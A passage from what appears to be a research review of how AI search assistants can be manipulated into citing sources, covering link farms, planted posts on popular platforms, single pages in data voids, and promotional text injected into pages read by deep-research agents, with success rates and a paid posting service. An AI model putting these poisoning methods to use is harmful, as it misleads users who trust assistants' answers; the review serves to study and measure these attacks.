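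Attacks can leave both sellers and buyers worse off. In an experiment with four competing products, Nestaas and colleagues varied the number of attackers. Each seller did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but all of them got fewer recommendations when all attacked than when none did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Claude 3 Opus, which they tested through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks, leaving the buyer without a useful answer.

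Tian and colleagues built a system that diagnoses why a page isn't cited and makes specific repairs. It raised citation rates by 15% to 40% in relative terms while changing about 5% of the content, whereas general rewriting methods changed 25%. Some pages still lost to dominant competitors after every repair. General rewriting also made citation less likely for pages on some specialized topics.

### Why these experiments cannot measure link authority

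A researcher might test a model on two copies of the same page about lawn care, one with 10,000 links from other sites and the other with none. If both copies have the same address and the same place in the list, the model receives identical input both times. The experiment will show no effect of links, however much they matter on the real web.

Links mainly affect which pages a search retrieves and in what order, and experiments that use a fixed set of documents hold both constant. Older links may also have helped the model learn to recognize a site's name during training, but new links from a link farm cannot change a model that is already trained, so in the short run they can affect its answers only through search.

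The experiments on position therefore provide half of what is needed to estimate the value of a link farm. In the shopping test by Puerto and colleagues, for instance, moving a page to the top of the context raised it 2.77 places in the answer. The estimate would also require knowing how many links it takes to move a page to the top.

*SAGEO Arena* comes closest to being able to answer that, because its pages compete for retrieval. Its retriever and reranker currently score only text. Researchers could add PageRank to the ranking, build a link farm around one page, and follow that page through retrieval, reranking and citation. The result would depend heavily on the weight they gave links, so they would need to repeat the test across the range of weights that commercial search engines might plausibly use.

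## Live experiments with spam sites and planted pages

In a live experiment, a page must appear in a real search before it can influence an answer, a step most laboratory studies skip. Researchers have run these experiments with existing spam sites and with pages they wrote themselves. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI search systems on 1,000 real spam sites, 200 of them link farms, and reported in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* that the systems blocked 99.78% of the spam.

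### Link farms that already ranked on Google

Chen and colleagues searched Google for 11,800 terms, some related to illegal content and others trending. They used software to look for five kinds of spam among the top 50 results for each term. They kept 200 sites of each kind from the 1,602 matches and called the collection SEO-Bench. They then queried each system three times with the term that had led to each site and checked whether the answers cited that site.

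To find link farms, the software loaded a site twice and checked whether at least a fifth of its links had changed, which would suggest that a machine generates the pages. The researchers checked 100 of the flagged sites by hand, and 92 were link farms.

A site could be left out of an answer in three ways. Each percentage in the table covers only the cases that reached the stage it describes.

| System | No search ran | Search didn't retrieve the link farm | Answer didn't cite the retrieved link farm |
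|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 61.5% | Hidden | 100% of searched cases |
| Gemini | 12.0% | Hidden | 100% of searched cases |
| Perplexity | 3.5% | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Komo | 0% | 98.5% | 33.3% |
| Open WebUI | 17.9% | 95.7% | 100% |
| Khoj | 21.0% | 98.1% | 100% |
| STORM | 0% | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Perplexica | 0% | 100% | None retrieved |
| GPT Researcher | 3.9% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Average, as published | 13.3% | 98.7% | 79.2% |

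Multiplying these averages (0.867 × 0.013 × 0.208) gives a citation in about 0.2% of link farm cases, so the systems blocked about 99.8%. The paper reports 99.96%, which doesn't follow from its own stage rates.

The last column depends on very few sites. The percentages imply that Komo retrieved three link farms and cited two, while Perplexity and STORM each retrieved two and cited one. That makes about four citations in 1,800 combinations of site and system.

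These link farms rarely got into answers, but that doesn't show that the systems recognized them as spam. The researchers picked the sites from Google's top 50, so Google's own blocking rate was zero by design. Almost any other search, even a slightly different one on Google, would have missed many of them. When the researchers gave Google the AI systems' reworded queries, 98.16% of the spam sites failed to appear, though some may have dropped out of Google's results since they were picked.

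The experiment needed a comparison with harmless pages. An assistant that reads only ten pages, all from Google's top 50, will miss 80% of that top 50, whether or not the pages are spam. If the assistants cited harmless pages much more often than link farms in the same positions, that would be evidence of resistance.

Some of the blocking was also accidental. Across all five kinds of spam, ChatGPT ran no search in 75.8% of cases, so it did not judge any websites in those cases. In about 69% of them, it treated the search term as a statement instead of a question, and in the rest it refused for safety reasons.

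The link farms came from searches for trending terms that had little to do with the farms' content, so a system could have rejected them as irrelevant without considering their links. A farm that promoted a lawn care page in searches about lawn care would be a harder test. The models tested, GPT-4o-mini for ChatGPT and version 1.5 for Gemini, are also several generations behind current ones.

### New sites that linked to each other

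Chen and colleagues also built 450 blog sites that recommended invented brands of the same type of product. Of the nine groups of 50 sites, one was plain, one mixed advertising into copied news, and seven used techniques aimed at AI search. In one of those seven, all 50 sites linked to one another.

The researchers then asked each assistant to recommend a product using only their test domain. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open the sites, which left seven systems. The published figures are each group's share of the successes, so an even split would give every group 11.1%.

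The interlinked sites got between 2.2% and 10.4% of the successful retrievals, below an even share on every system. They did better than the plain sites on three systems and worse on four. Sites with shorter blocks of text got more than an even share on six of the seven systems, reaching as much as 65.2%.

This is weak evidence that link farms don't work, because links had little chance to help these sites. When 50 pages link only to one another, the PageRank formula gives each of them exactly the score of an average web page, without the large boost that a farm gives a single target. Because of the restriction to one domain, the sites also competed only with each other and shared whatever standing that domain had.

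Some samples were also tiny. Perplexity's shares at the final stage are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests that it recommended test sites only eight times, and an interlinked site only once.

### Posts on sites that assistants already cite

A spammer can avoid building a site's reputation by posting on a site that already has one. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University first identified the sites that assistants cite. They put 120 questions to ten assistants, four mainly English-language and six Chinese, and collected 17,211 citations. The share of citations that went to the 20 most-cited domains ranged from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Baidu's Wenxin.

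On average, ordinary users could publish on 8.2 of an assistant's ten most-cited domains. The researchers tried opening accounts on 22 publishing platforms and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to both registration and posting.

They then wrote articles on three topics and posted each article on nine platforms, chosen because assistants often cited them. Each article contained invented names and statistics, which served as markers to show whether an answer had drawn on it. One article described a fictional engineering method called the Cactus Gravity Protocol. Within seven days, eight of the ten assistants had cited a post about it.

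| Topic | Assistants that cited a post | Responses citing a post | Responses repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering method | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Whether AI will replace junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The response rates look high partly because they count responses only from the day an assistant first cited a post and leave out assistants that never did. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 responses cited a post and 7.5% repeated a marker.

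The posts did worst on the real debate about programmers, where they competed with a large existing literature. This is consistent with the method working best in a data void, but the three topics also differed in other ways.

The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a toy, a theme park and a bookstore. They published one post about each topic on each of three platforms that had done well in the first test. Nine of the ten topics appeared in answers within a week. The tenth, a scented storage box, did not, apparently because assistants misread its name. Of the 2,100 responses in this test, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker. DeepSeek cited none of the posts in either test.

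The replication makes it unlikely that the first result was due to a lucky choice of topic. But all ten subjects were fictional, so it provides no further evidence about subjects that reliable sources cover.

Commercial services already offer this kind of posting. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to publicize a fictional imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, from accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour after that, the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. The test shows that such a service can work, but one purchase is too few to estimate how often.

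#### How much the site mattered

To test directly whether the choice of site mattered, the researchers wrote two similar articles about each of five obscure travel destinations. They put one on a site that assistants often cited and the other on a site that assistants rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site was the first to appear in an answer.

The researchers then added posts on the less favored sites until one appeared. The most successful case took 20 posts. A self-hosted WordPress site still had no citations a week after 40 posts.

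According to the paper's abstract, one favored post had more citation impact than over 20 others. This claim goes beyond the experiment, which counted how many posts it took to get a first appearance and did not compare the total citations each side received.

The new posts are unlikely to have had many links of their own, so the advantage probably came from the site. One explanation is host-level authority. Another is that crawlers visit popular sites constantly and may take more than a week to find a new blog. In that case, the assistant would miss the blog because its search engine hadn't indexed it yet, not because the assistant distrusted it.

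Ownership also seems to affect which sites an assistant cites. ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, gave 25.9% of its citations to ByteDance's own sites, 13.5 times those sites' share on the other assistants. The factor was similar for Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, and Baidu's sites. Links from the rest of the web would not explain this pattern, but each company's better access to its own content might.

### A single page in a data void

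In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) at New York University Abu Dhabi planted just one page for each claim. They invented 56 harmless claims in subjects such as business, health and law, and checked that little or nothing about them existed online. One was that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red.

After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each story in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, which gave 504 responses. They counted a response as a success if it cited the page, used its content without citing it, or only listed it as a source. By this measure, 31% of the responses were successes, and nearly all of those cited the page.

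The researchers compared three levels of what they call visibility:

| Assistant | Established domain, 20 pages | New site, submitted to Google, 21 pages | New site, not submitted, 15 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38.4% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 51.7% | 30.2% | 0% |
| All three | 56.1% | 29.1% | 0% |

The paper reports an odds ratio of 17.5 for the established domain, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. This ratio compares the domain with the average of all three levels, and the level with no successes lowers that average. The ratio for new sites that the researchers submitted to Google is 3.43 on the same scale. Dividing 17.5 by 3.43 shows that the established domain had about 5.1 times the odds of success of those new sites. Without the statistical model's adjustments, the raw percentages give a ratio of 3.1.

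This smaller advantage did not appear on every assistant. On ChatGPT the new sites did slightly better, with 27 successes in 63 against 23 in 60, though that gap could easily be chance. The overall ratio does not show this difference between assistants because the model estimates one visibility effect for all three. Most of the advantage came from Gemini, which searched through Google. That fits the evidence that Google uses links and site-wide signals, but it also fits several other explanations.

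"Visibility" combines several factors that a search engine might consider. The established domain was more than six years old and had backlinks (links from other sites), other indexed pages and automatic indexing by Google. The new sites had none of these advantages at the start, and the researchers submitted some of their pages by hand. The odds ratio therefore can't isolate the effect of backlinks. Guerra and colleagues say that separating these factors would require another study.

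The two kinds of new site make a cleaner comparison because, apart from their stories, they differed only in whether the researchers had submitted the pages to Google. The success rate was 0% for the unsubmitted pages and 29.1% for the submitted ones, so getting found was evidently a large part of the problem. Crawlers often find pages by following links, which means backlinks could matter even to a search engine that ignored them in ranking. All the new sites were on GitHub Pages, a popular free host, and may also have benefited from its reputation.

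Of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page, 26.8% included a warning or expressed doubt. Skeptical questions made such caution more common (18 of 44 responses, compared with 8 of 50 for neutral questions) but had no clear effect on whether the page appeared. An earlier study that Guerra and colleagues cite also attributed chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids.

### Comments on pages that research agents already read

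An attacker who adds a comment to an existing page doesn't need the search engine to find or rank a new one. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies this attack on deep-research agents, which run many searches and compile the results into a long report.

The experiment used live search but simulated the comment instead of posting it. Software intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added a short promotion for a fictional product or business to a page that the search had returned. The experiment covered 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and canceling a subscription, and three open-source agents running GPT-4o-mini.

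For each agent and topic, the researchers altered the user-written page that had come up most often in earlier runs. In this test they added about 13 words to the short extract that appears with a search result:

| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the fictional entity | Report named it when the page was returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
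| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The 38–51% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from the last column. Over all runs, including those in which the search never returned the page, the rate was 22–37%. Reports named the fictional entity only when the search had returned an altered page.

Reading the whole page gave only limited protection. When the researchers added about 130 words to the end of three full Reddit threads per topic, the reports still named the entity in 30–53% of the runs that retrieved one of those threads. The added text made up less than 4% of everything the agent had retrieved.

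The page's links, age and address stayed the same, so the added text held a position that other people's contributions had earned. This is an extreme form of host-level authority, because the attacker benefits from the standing of a particular page as well as the site's.

Real comments would probably succeed less often, because a moderator might delete them or the search engine might show a different extract. The researchers had also picked each page using the agents' own search records for the same questions. In a separate test with a more varied set of 460 questions about medical supplements, the search returned an altered page 21.5% of the time, and 10% of reports recommended a fictional compound.

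The two commercial agents the researchers examined differed greatly in their exposure to user-written pages, which supplied 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in OpenAI's version. The researchers didn't attack either agent, because that would have required putting false content on the live web.

Avoiding user-written pages may lower quality only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms that host such pages in Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still consider the loss important, since an automated score may not reflect the value of first-hand experience.

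### Whether more posts help

More posts on a favored site did bring more citations. Liu and colleagues published between 1 and 20 articles about each of six invented products on the Chinese portal Sohu:

| Articles published | Citations across ten assistants | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 61 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 65 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 80 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 98 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 128 | 6.4 |

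Twenty times as many articles brought 5.3 times as many citations. But each row covers a different product, and some product names may have been easier to find. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles, however many there were.

Zhang and colleagues also found that altering several pages usually worked better than altering one. With three altered pages, the share of reports naming the fictional entity rose on every agent, to between 33% and 46%. Altering every returned page from a forum section raised the share further on STORM, to 51.4%, but lowered it on OmniThink to 20.0%, slightly below the rate for a single page. OmniThink keeps only the passages that best match each part of its report, so it may have discarded the additional copies.

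These results differ from the mathematics of link farms, in which each new page adds the same amount to the target's PageRank. Here, the additional posts can be retrieved themselves, so they compete for the same few places in an answer. Even 40 posts may produce nothing on a site that search engines ignore. Guerra and colleagues showed that one indexed page can be enough in a data void.

None of the four studies tested whether many planted posts can outweigh a reliable source that contradicts them. Laboratory work suggests that models give repeated claims too much weight, so this would be worth testing with live search.

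### Whether wording helps

The studies seem to disagree about wording. In the test of purpose-built sites, shorter blocks of text did well on most systems, as did pages that repeated likely rewordings of the question. Guerra and colleagues found no benefit from five features that GEO guides recommend, including statistics, technical terms and an early summary.

The competition the pages faced may explain much of this. The purpose-built sites shared a domain and had similar content, so the text was almost all an assistant could use to choose between them. In a data void there may be only one page to find, and an attractive summary doesn't help a page that the search engine hasn't indexed. This agrees with laboratory tests in which rewriting helped little once pages had to compete for retrieval.

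The negative result for GEO features is less certain than it looks, because only 10 of the 56 pages lacked the features and those 10 told different stories from the other 46. Some stories were much easier to spread than others. The variation between stories that Guerra and colleagues report is enough on its own to leave an odds ratio anywhere from about one third to two, which includes the twofold effect they say they can rule out. Large benefits from GEO features look unlikely, but moderate ones remain possible.

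Even a short promotion can affect an agent's report once the agent has retrieved it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with questions about canceling a Comcast subscription, varying the length of the text they added to promote a fictional business. With about 8 words, the reports named the business in 15–43% of the runs that retrieved the page, depending on the agent. With about 13 words, the range was 50–72%. Much longer text did not consistently raise the rate further.

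Results also varied by subject. In runs that retrieved the altered page, the agents named a fictional roadside assistance service 45–100% of the time and a fictional cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time. Models may scrutinize unknown cryptocurrencies more closely, or an unfamiliar breakdown service may fit more naturally into a list of alternatives. The Fudan team wrote all its posts in the same optimized style, so its results don't show how much the wording contributed.

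### An experiment that would vary only backlinks

The evidence that a host site's standing has an effect is fairly strong, since it comes from two live experiments on different sets of assistants. But neither experiment changed only the links to a site. An established site has more links than a new one, but also a longer history, more visitors, more frequent crawling and a name that may appear in the model's training data. The link farms in SEO-Bench don't isolate the effect of links either, because they differ from reputable sites in almost every respect.

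A direct test could use pairs of new sites that disagree about one fact on an invented, harmless topic. For example, the two sites might disagree about whether a fictional variety of grass grows to 10 or 14 centimeters. Researchers would register both domains on the same day, use the same hosting company, and randomly assign the claims to the sites. They would then submit both sites for indexing and wait until both were indexed, so that links could no longer help a site by leading a crawler to it.

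Only then would the researchers choose one site in each pair at random and assign the pair to one of four conditions:

| Condition | What the chosen site receives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No links or mentions | Differences that arise by chance |
| Link farm | Links from 100 new sites with no outside links | The value of links that anyone can manufacture |
| Mention | Its name, without a link, on five established sites | The value of being named |
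| Genuine link | The same text on five established sites, with the name as a link | The value of being named and linked |

The difference between the last two conditions would be the effect of the link itself. The pages that mention the site must not repeat its claim about the grass, or an assistant might retrieve them as supporting evidence. The other site in each pair would get no links. Its claim would give the assistant an alternative, since a weak page might otherwise succeed only because nothing else existed.

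For each question, the researchers would record both sites' positions in ordinary search results, which site the assistant retrieved (where that is visible), which it cited and which height it gave. If links improved a site's position on Google but not its chance of appearing in the assistant's answers, the assistant probably uses a different ranking. The researchers could then move the links to the other site in each pair. If the assistant switched to citing that site, a hidden difference between the sites would be very unlikely to explain the results.

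The experiment would have to be larger than the ones so far. If links had no effect, the linked site should be the one cited in half of the pairs where the assistant cites exactly one site. An 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 85 such pairs per condition. If the assistant cites exactly one site in only 40% of pairs, each condition needs about 210 topics, compared with 56 in the whole Abu Dhabi study. Repeating a question many times would not replace additional topics, because the answers would all concern the same two sites.

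If the links had no effect, that finding would apply only to the number and kind of links tested. Five links might be too few, or a search engine might take months to give a new site credit for them. The researchers could check both possibilities by adding a condition with 50 genuine links and measuring again after six months.

The link farm condition would also break Google's spam rules. Researchers could run that condition on a private search engine, where they control the ranking. The live experiment could then be limited to mentions and genuine links from sites whose owners have agreed to take part.

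## Audits of which sources assistants cite

Researchers audit commercial assistants by asking them many questions and recording the sources they cite. These audits have found that assistants often cite popular websites, but many of the pages they cite rank poorly on Google or don't appear there at all. Pages with more links get more citations from Gemini, and barely more from ChatGPT. Although audits cover real products, most only observe citations without changing anything to test its effect, so they are weak evidence about why an assistant chose a source.

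### Overlap with Google's results

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with five AI search systems on 4,706 English queries in September 2025. On average, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews consulted were missing from Google's top 10 for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100. The overlap was even lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for a version of GPT-4o that always searches.

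Most of the cited sites were among the million most popular websites, as ranked by Tranco. The share was 85% for AI Overviews and 83% for Gemini, compared with 89% for the sites in Google's ordinary results.

For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Liu and colleagues ran 11,500 queries on December 7 and 8, 2025, and analyzed the 7,439 for which Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash all returned sources. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of pages two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Google's ordinary results scored 0.18 against AI Overviews and 0.16 against Gemini. Two nine-page lists with three pages in common would score 3/15, or 0.20.

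| | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources from the 1,000 most popular sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First-listed sources from those sites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Similarity when the same query runs twice | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The difference in popularity is largest for the source listed first. But publishers cause part of Gemini's gap. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the New York Times, because they tell Google not to use their pages for it. Those sites presumably have excellent link profiles, so their absence is not evidence of how Gemini ranks pages.

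Low overlap with Google is also poor evidence that links don't matter. Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing on 100 queries, using an overlap measure that gives more weight to top results. Google and Bing scored 0.14, lower than Google and AI Overviews (0.23) or Google and Gemini (0.21). Two engines can both use links and still return different pages, because they have different indexes and combine their signals differently.

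ChatGPT's overlap with Google looks smaller. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sent to the browser between March and July 2026. In their main test, they asked 80 questions 20 times each on two settings, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. Google's first five pages of results contained 9.4% of the web pages that GPT-5.3 cited and 6.4% of those that GPT-5.5 cited. For whole sites, the figures were 26.1% and 22.8%.

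Those percentages probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers searched Google with the original question, but ChatGPT reworded it in every run they could observe in these two settings. They also compared one set of Google results with everything ChatGPT cited across 20 runs. And they counted supporting pages attached to a chosen source, even though users may never see those pages.

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) accounted for the rewording by searching Google with the assistants' own queries. They had collected daily answers to 651 questions about home internet in the United States from June to September 2026, then repeated the questions through the companies' developer interfaces. ChatGPT's interface lists the pages that a search returned, and 97% of those pages were absent from Google's top 50, although about half came from websites that did appear there.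 Even for Gemini, which uses Google Search, 93% of the cited pages were absent.

Data from the search consultant Kevin Indig seem to contradict this. Search Engine Land reports that in his data ChatGPT cited 43.2% of the pages that ranked first on Google. Some of the conflict arises because this figure is a share of top-ranked pages, not a share of citations. If ChatGPT answers 100 questions with six citations each, and cites the top Google page in 43 of the answers, those pages make up only 43 of 600 citations, or 7%.

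Arithmetic can't explain all of the difference between the two findings. When Chen and Koudas searched Google for the questions as asked, at most 0.6% of the cited pages were in the top 10. ChatGPT cited about three pages per question, so fewer than two questions in 100 would have led it to cite a top-10 page. Their replay used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on questions from one industry. ChatGPT's server labels suggest that the share of results it takes from Google varies greatly with the type of account, so each finding may be right for a different version of the product.

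### Third-party coverage

Assistants may prefer certain kinds of sites regardless of their links. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, wrote 1,000 requests to rank consumer products and services, such as the best smartphones, and compared Google's top 10 with the sources cited by a search version of GPT-4o. A model sorted the sites into brands' own sites, social platforms, and "earned" media, meaning independent news, review and comparison sites. The table gives the share of earned media:

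| Sector | Google, US | GPT-4o, US | Google, Canada | GPT-4o, Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 51.7% | 92.1% | 54.1% | 77.6% |
| Cars | 45.1% | 81.9% | 40.6% | 69.1% |
| Software | 45.4% | 72.7% | 31.8% | 74.2% |

GPT-4o cited almost no social platforms, which supplied 11% to 23% of Google's results.

The pattern is consistent, but it may not extend far beyond requests for rankings, which comparison sites publish. In the home internet study, 64.3% of ChatGPT's citations went to providers' own websites, compared with 16.8% of Gemini's. The questions in that study covered topics such as equipment and customer support, for which the provider is often the obvious source. The models were also about a year newer.

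Earned media also differs from link authority. A respected newspaper and a new site full of mass-produced "best mower" lists could each count as an independent comparison site under this definition. A preference for third-party coverage could therefore help a content farm that poses as a reviewer.

### Correlations between links, mentions and visibility

The most widely available figures on links come from firms that sell optimization software or advice. These firms have good data and a commercial interest in finding that something their customers can buy makes a difference.

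Ahrefs sells search optimization tools, including one that tracks brands in AI answers. Its study *An Analysis of AI Overview Brand Visibility Factors (75K Brands Studied)* used Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the same items. A value of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship. The number of web pages naming a brand had a correlation of 0.664 with how often AI Overviews named it. The correlation was much lower for Domain Rating, Ahrefs' score for link strength (0.326), for the number of sites linking to the brand (0.295) and for total backlinks (0.218).

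Linehan, a marketer at Ahrefs, extended the comparison to more assistants in *Top Brand Visibility Factors in ChatGPT, AI Mode, and AI Overviews*. Web mentions had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 with brand visibility, and YouTube mentions had a slightly higher correlation of about 0.74. Domain Rating had a correlation of only 0.266 with visibility in ChatGPT.

Ahrefs's results may overstate how much more mentions matter than links. Ahrefs was predicting mentions in answers rather than citations of pages, which favored a count of mentions elsewhere as a predictor. The sample also included only sites with a Domain Rating above 40. Leaving out weakly linked sites narrows the range of link scores, which usually lowers a correlation.

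SE Ranking, which sells a ChatGPT visibility tracker, analyzed 129,000 domains and found that the number of linking sites was the strongest predictor of ChatGPT citations (Deda, 2025, *How to optimize for ChatGPT*). Domains with up to 2,500 linking sites averaged 1.6 to 1.8 citations, and those with over 350,000 averaged 8.4. Deda gives averages for each band but no correlation coefficients. The claim that well-linked sites are "3.5x more likely" to be cited seems to be based on a ratio of average citation counts (5.6 to 1.6), not probabilities.

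The marketing agency Seer Interactive has published mixed results on backlinks. Its *STUDY*, which covered 10,000 GPT-4o answers, found a correlation of about 0.65 between page-one Google rankings and brand mentions, and a weak or neutral effect for backlinks. In the agency's *What If the Best GEO Strategy Is the One You Stopped Investing*, total backlinks had correlations of 0.845 in travel and 0.529 in technology.

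The second set of numbers is highly uncertain. The published p-values are consistent with samples of only about 10 travel and 20 technology data points. With 20 points, a measured correlation of 0.529 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8.

### The problem with famous firms

A famous firm has more links than an obscure one, but it also has more mentions, more text about it in training data, more searches for its name and usually more pages. Any of these could get it into an answer, so if an audit measures only links, their apparent effect will include the effects of the other factors.

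Suppose an assistant is asked about lawn mowers. Ten famous manufacturers have links from 50,000 sites each, and the assistant names each of them in 40% of its answers. Ninety small manufacturers have links from 500 sites each, and the assistant names each of them in 2%. Links predict mentions almost perfectly across the 100 firms, but these figures are not evidence that the assistant would name a small manufacturer more often if that manufacturer bought links from another 49,500 sites.

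Chen and Koudas reduced this problem by comparing pages on the same website, where the owner's fame is constant. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than pages without one, because frequently cited sites use such blocks more often. Within websites, pages with the block had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that could be chance. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) found the same kind of error with page speed. Large brands had many citations and slow pages, so slowness looked like an advantage until the researchers compared pages within each domain.

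Comparing pages within the same website, Chen and Koudas found 22.7% more citations for each standard deviation increase in the number of sites linking to a page. No feature of the page's text was associated with as large an increase. The strongest, a paragraph that closely matched a question, was associated with 15.5% more citations. The increase associated with links was 33.7% for Gemini but only 3.7% for ChatGPT.

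For ChatGPT, the researchers could also separate retrieval from selection. Once its search had returned a set of pages, links made no significant difference to which ones it cited, as one would expect if the model receives the text of the pages but not their links.

This is the best academic evidence on links, but it is still a correlation. The researchers collected the link data after the citations, so some pages may have gained links because people found them through an assistant. Comparing pages within a site also leaves out any effect of the site's overall authority. In a separate analysis, websites with one standard deviation more authority had 12.1% more citations in home internet, but 1.3% fewer among small vendors of business software.

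Green Flag Digital, a marketing agency, found a similar result for ChatGPT. Across 1,000 pages of the finance site Investopedia, pages with links from more sites were not cited more often. Among 999 finance domains, those with a Domain Rating of 90 or more received half of all citations, but this was because they had more cited pages rather than more citations per page. A large site can therefore account for many of the citations in an audit by covering more questions.

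Academic work on Chinese assistants is harder to interpret. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) used a model of 160,860 citations to predict how much of each source an answer used. A commercial site-quality score accounted for only 4.52% of the model's predictive power. But the model's inputs also included each site's name and domain, which accounted for 24% and could have captured much of any effect of authority. The study also doesn't predict whether an assistant cites a source at all.

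### How repeated mentions could influence an answer

Co-occurrence signals could produce the correlations with mentions through training, through retrieval, or by making several retrieved sources seem to agree.

The simplest way for a popular brand to gain an advantage is through training, because a model can name a familiar brand without searching. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, collected 19,200 answers to 80 shopping questions for the Italian market, half of them with web search turned off. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people searched Google for its name. Web search did not reduce the advantage of popular brands. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 without web search and 0.89 more with it.

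The names could come from memory or from search, since a popular brand is also easy to find online. When GPT-5.5 searched, at least one returned source contained the brand's name for 95.5% of its mentions. The home internet study suggests that memory plays a part, because 46% of the brands that ChatGPT added to an answer unprompted were not named on any cited page.

Memory can also affect retrieval. Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT's model, with search turned off, which brands it would recommend. The model later included those brands in its search queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for other brands. Searches for a brand tend to return pages about it, so a model can retrieve new evidence for a brand because it learned the name in training.

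Mentions on retrieved pages seem to matter most when the model has no prior information about the vendor. Among the small software vendors, the odds that ChatGPT named a vendor were 39.7 times as high when a cited third-party page named it, compared with 4.2 times for the large internet providers. An unknown vendor, or a spammer who can plant mentions, may therefore gain a lot from a single mention on a page the assistant cites.

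The effect of apparent agreement between pages is harder to isolate. Jiang and colleagues built a model to predict which names ChatGPT's cited pages would contain, and the number of different pages supporting a name was among the most useful predictors. But names on many pages are usually more relevant too, so this doesn't prove that repetition persuades the assistant. The laboratory test with duplicated tables is better evidence because the models changed their answers when the same claim appeared twice.

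#### What changing the name shows

Some experiments hold the facts constant and change only the name. Monaco and colleagues turned off web search, gave four models five product pages to rank, and changed the brand and product names on one page. That page's average position was 3.21 under its real names and 3.65 under invented ones, so the real names were worth 0.44 places. Rewriting the page while keeping its facts was worth about 0.02 places.

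Being recognized at all seems to matter more than being better known. With the same invented product name, a lesser-known real brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented brand, but a better-known brand ranked only 0.05 places above the lesser-known one, a difference that could be due to chance. However, both real brands appeared on a page written for another company's product, which may have hidden some of the benefit of fame.

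A familiar brand name can also hurt a product's ranking. In a similar experiment, Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's model profiles of competing products with the brand names hidden or shown. When the names were shown, Spectrum, a cable company, fell out of the top three 33 percentage points more often, while Google Fiber gained 12 points. The questions were about fiber internet, and the model evidently associates Spectrum with cable, so what a name appears next to can matter more than how often it appears.

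#### What training experiments would add

None of this shows that more mentions in training cause a model to recommend a brand. Researchers can test that only by training models on text written for the experiment, in which they control how often each name occurs. Song and colleagues' training experiment with invented shops comes close to this test. But each example compared two shops, so both names presumably appeared equally often, which leaves open whether frequency alone can create a preference.

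Researchers could directly test whether a model will recommend a product just because its name is familiar from training text. They could invent a few hundred herbicide names and add 10, 100 or 1,000 passages about each to the training text. Half of the names would appear in passages about lawn weeds and half in passages about an unrelated subject, such as boat paint. The researchers would then ask the model, without web search, what to use on a lawn. If the boat-paint names came up as often as the others, familiarity alone would be enough to get a name recommended. Comparing 1,000 copies of one passage with 1,000 different passages would show whether a content farm has to vary its text.

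Even a clear result would not apply directly to a commercial assistant, because its developers filter out most crawled text and a small model trained on a few invented names may learn differently from a large one.

### Instability between runs

An assistant can give different answers to the same question a few minutes apart. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, collected 60,000 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity between July 11 and 14, 2026. They ran each of 200 prompts 50 times per assistant in each of two countries, Germany and the United States. Two answers to the same prompt listed different items first 32% of the time.

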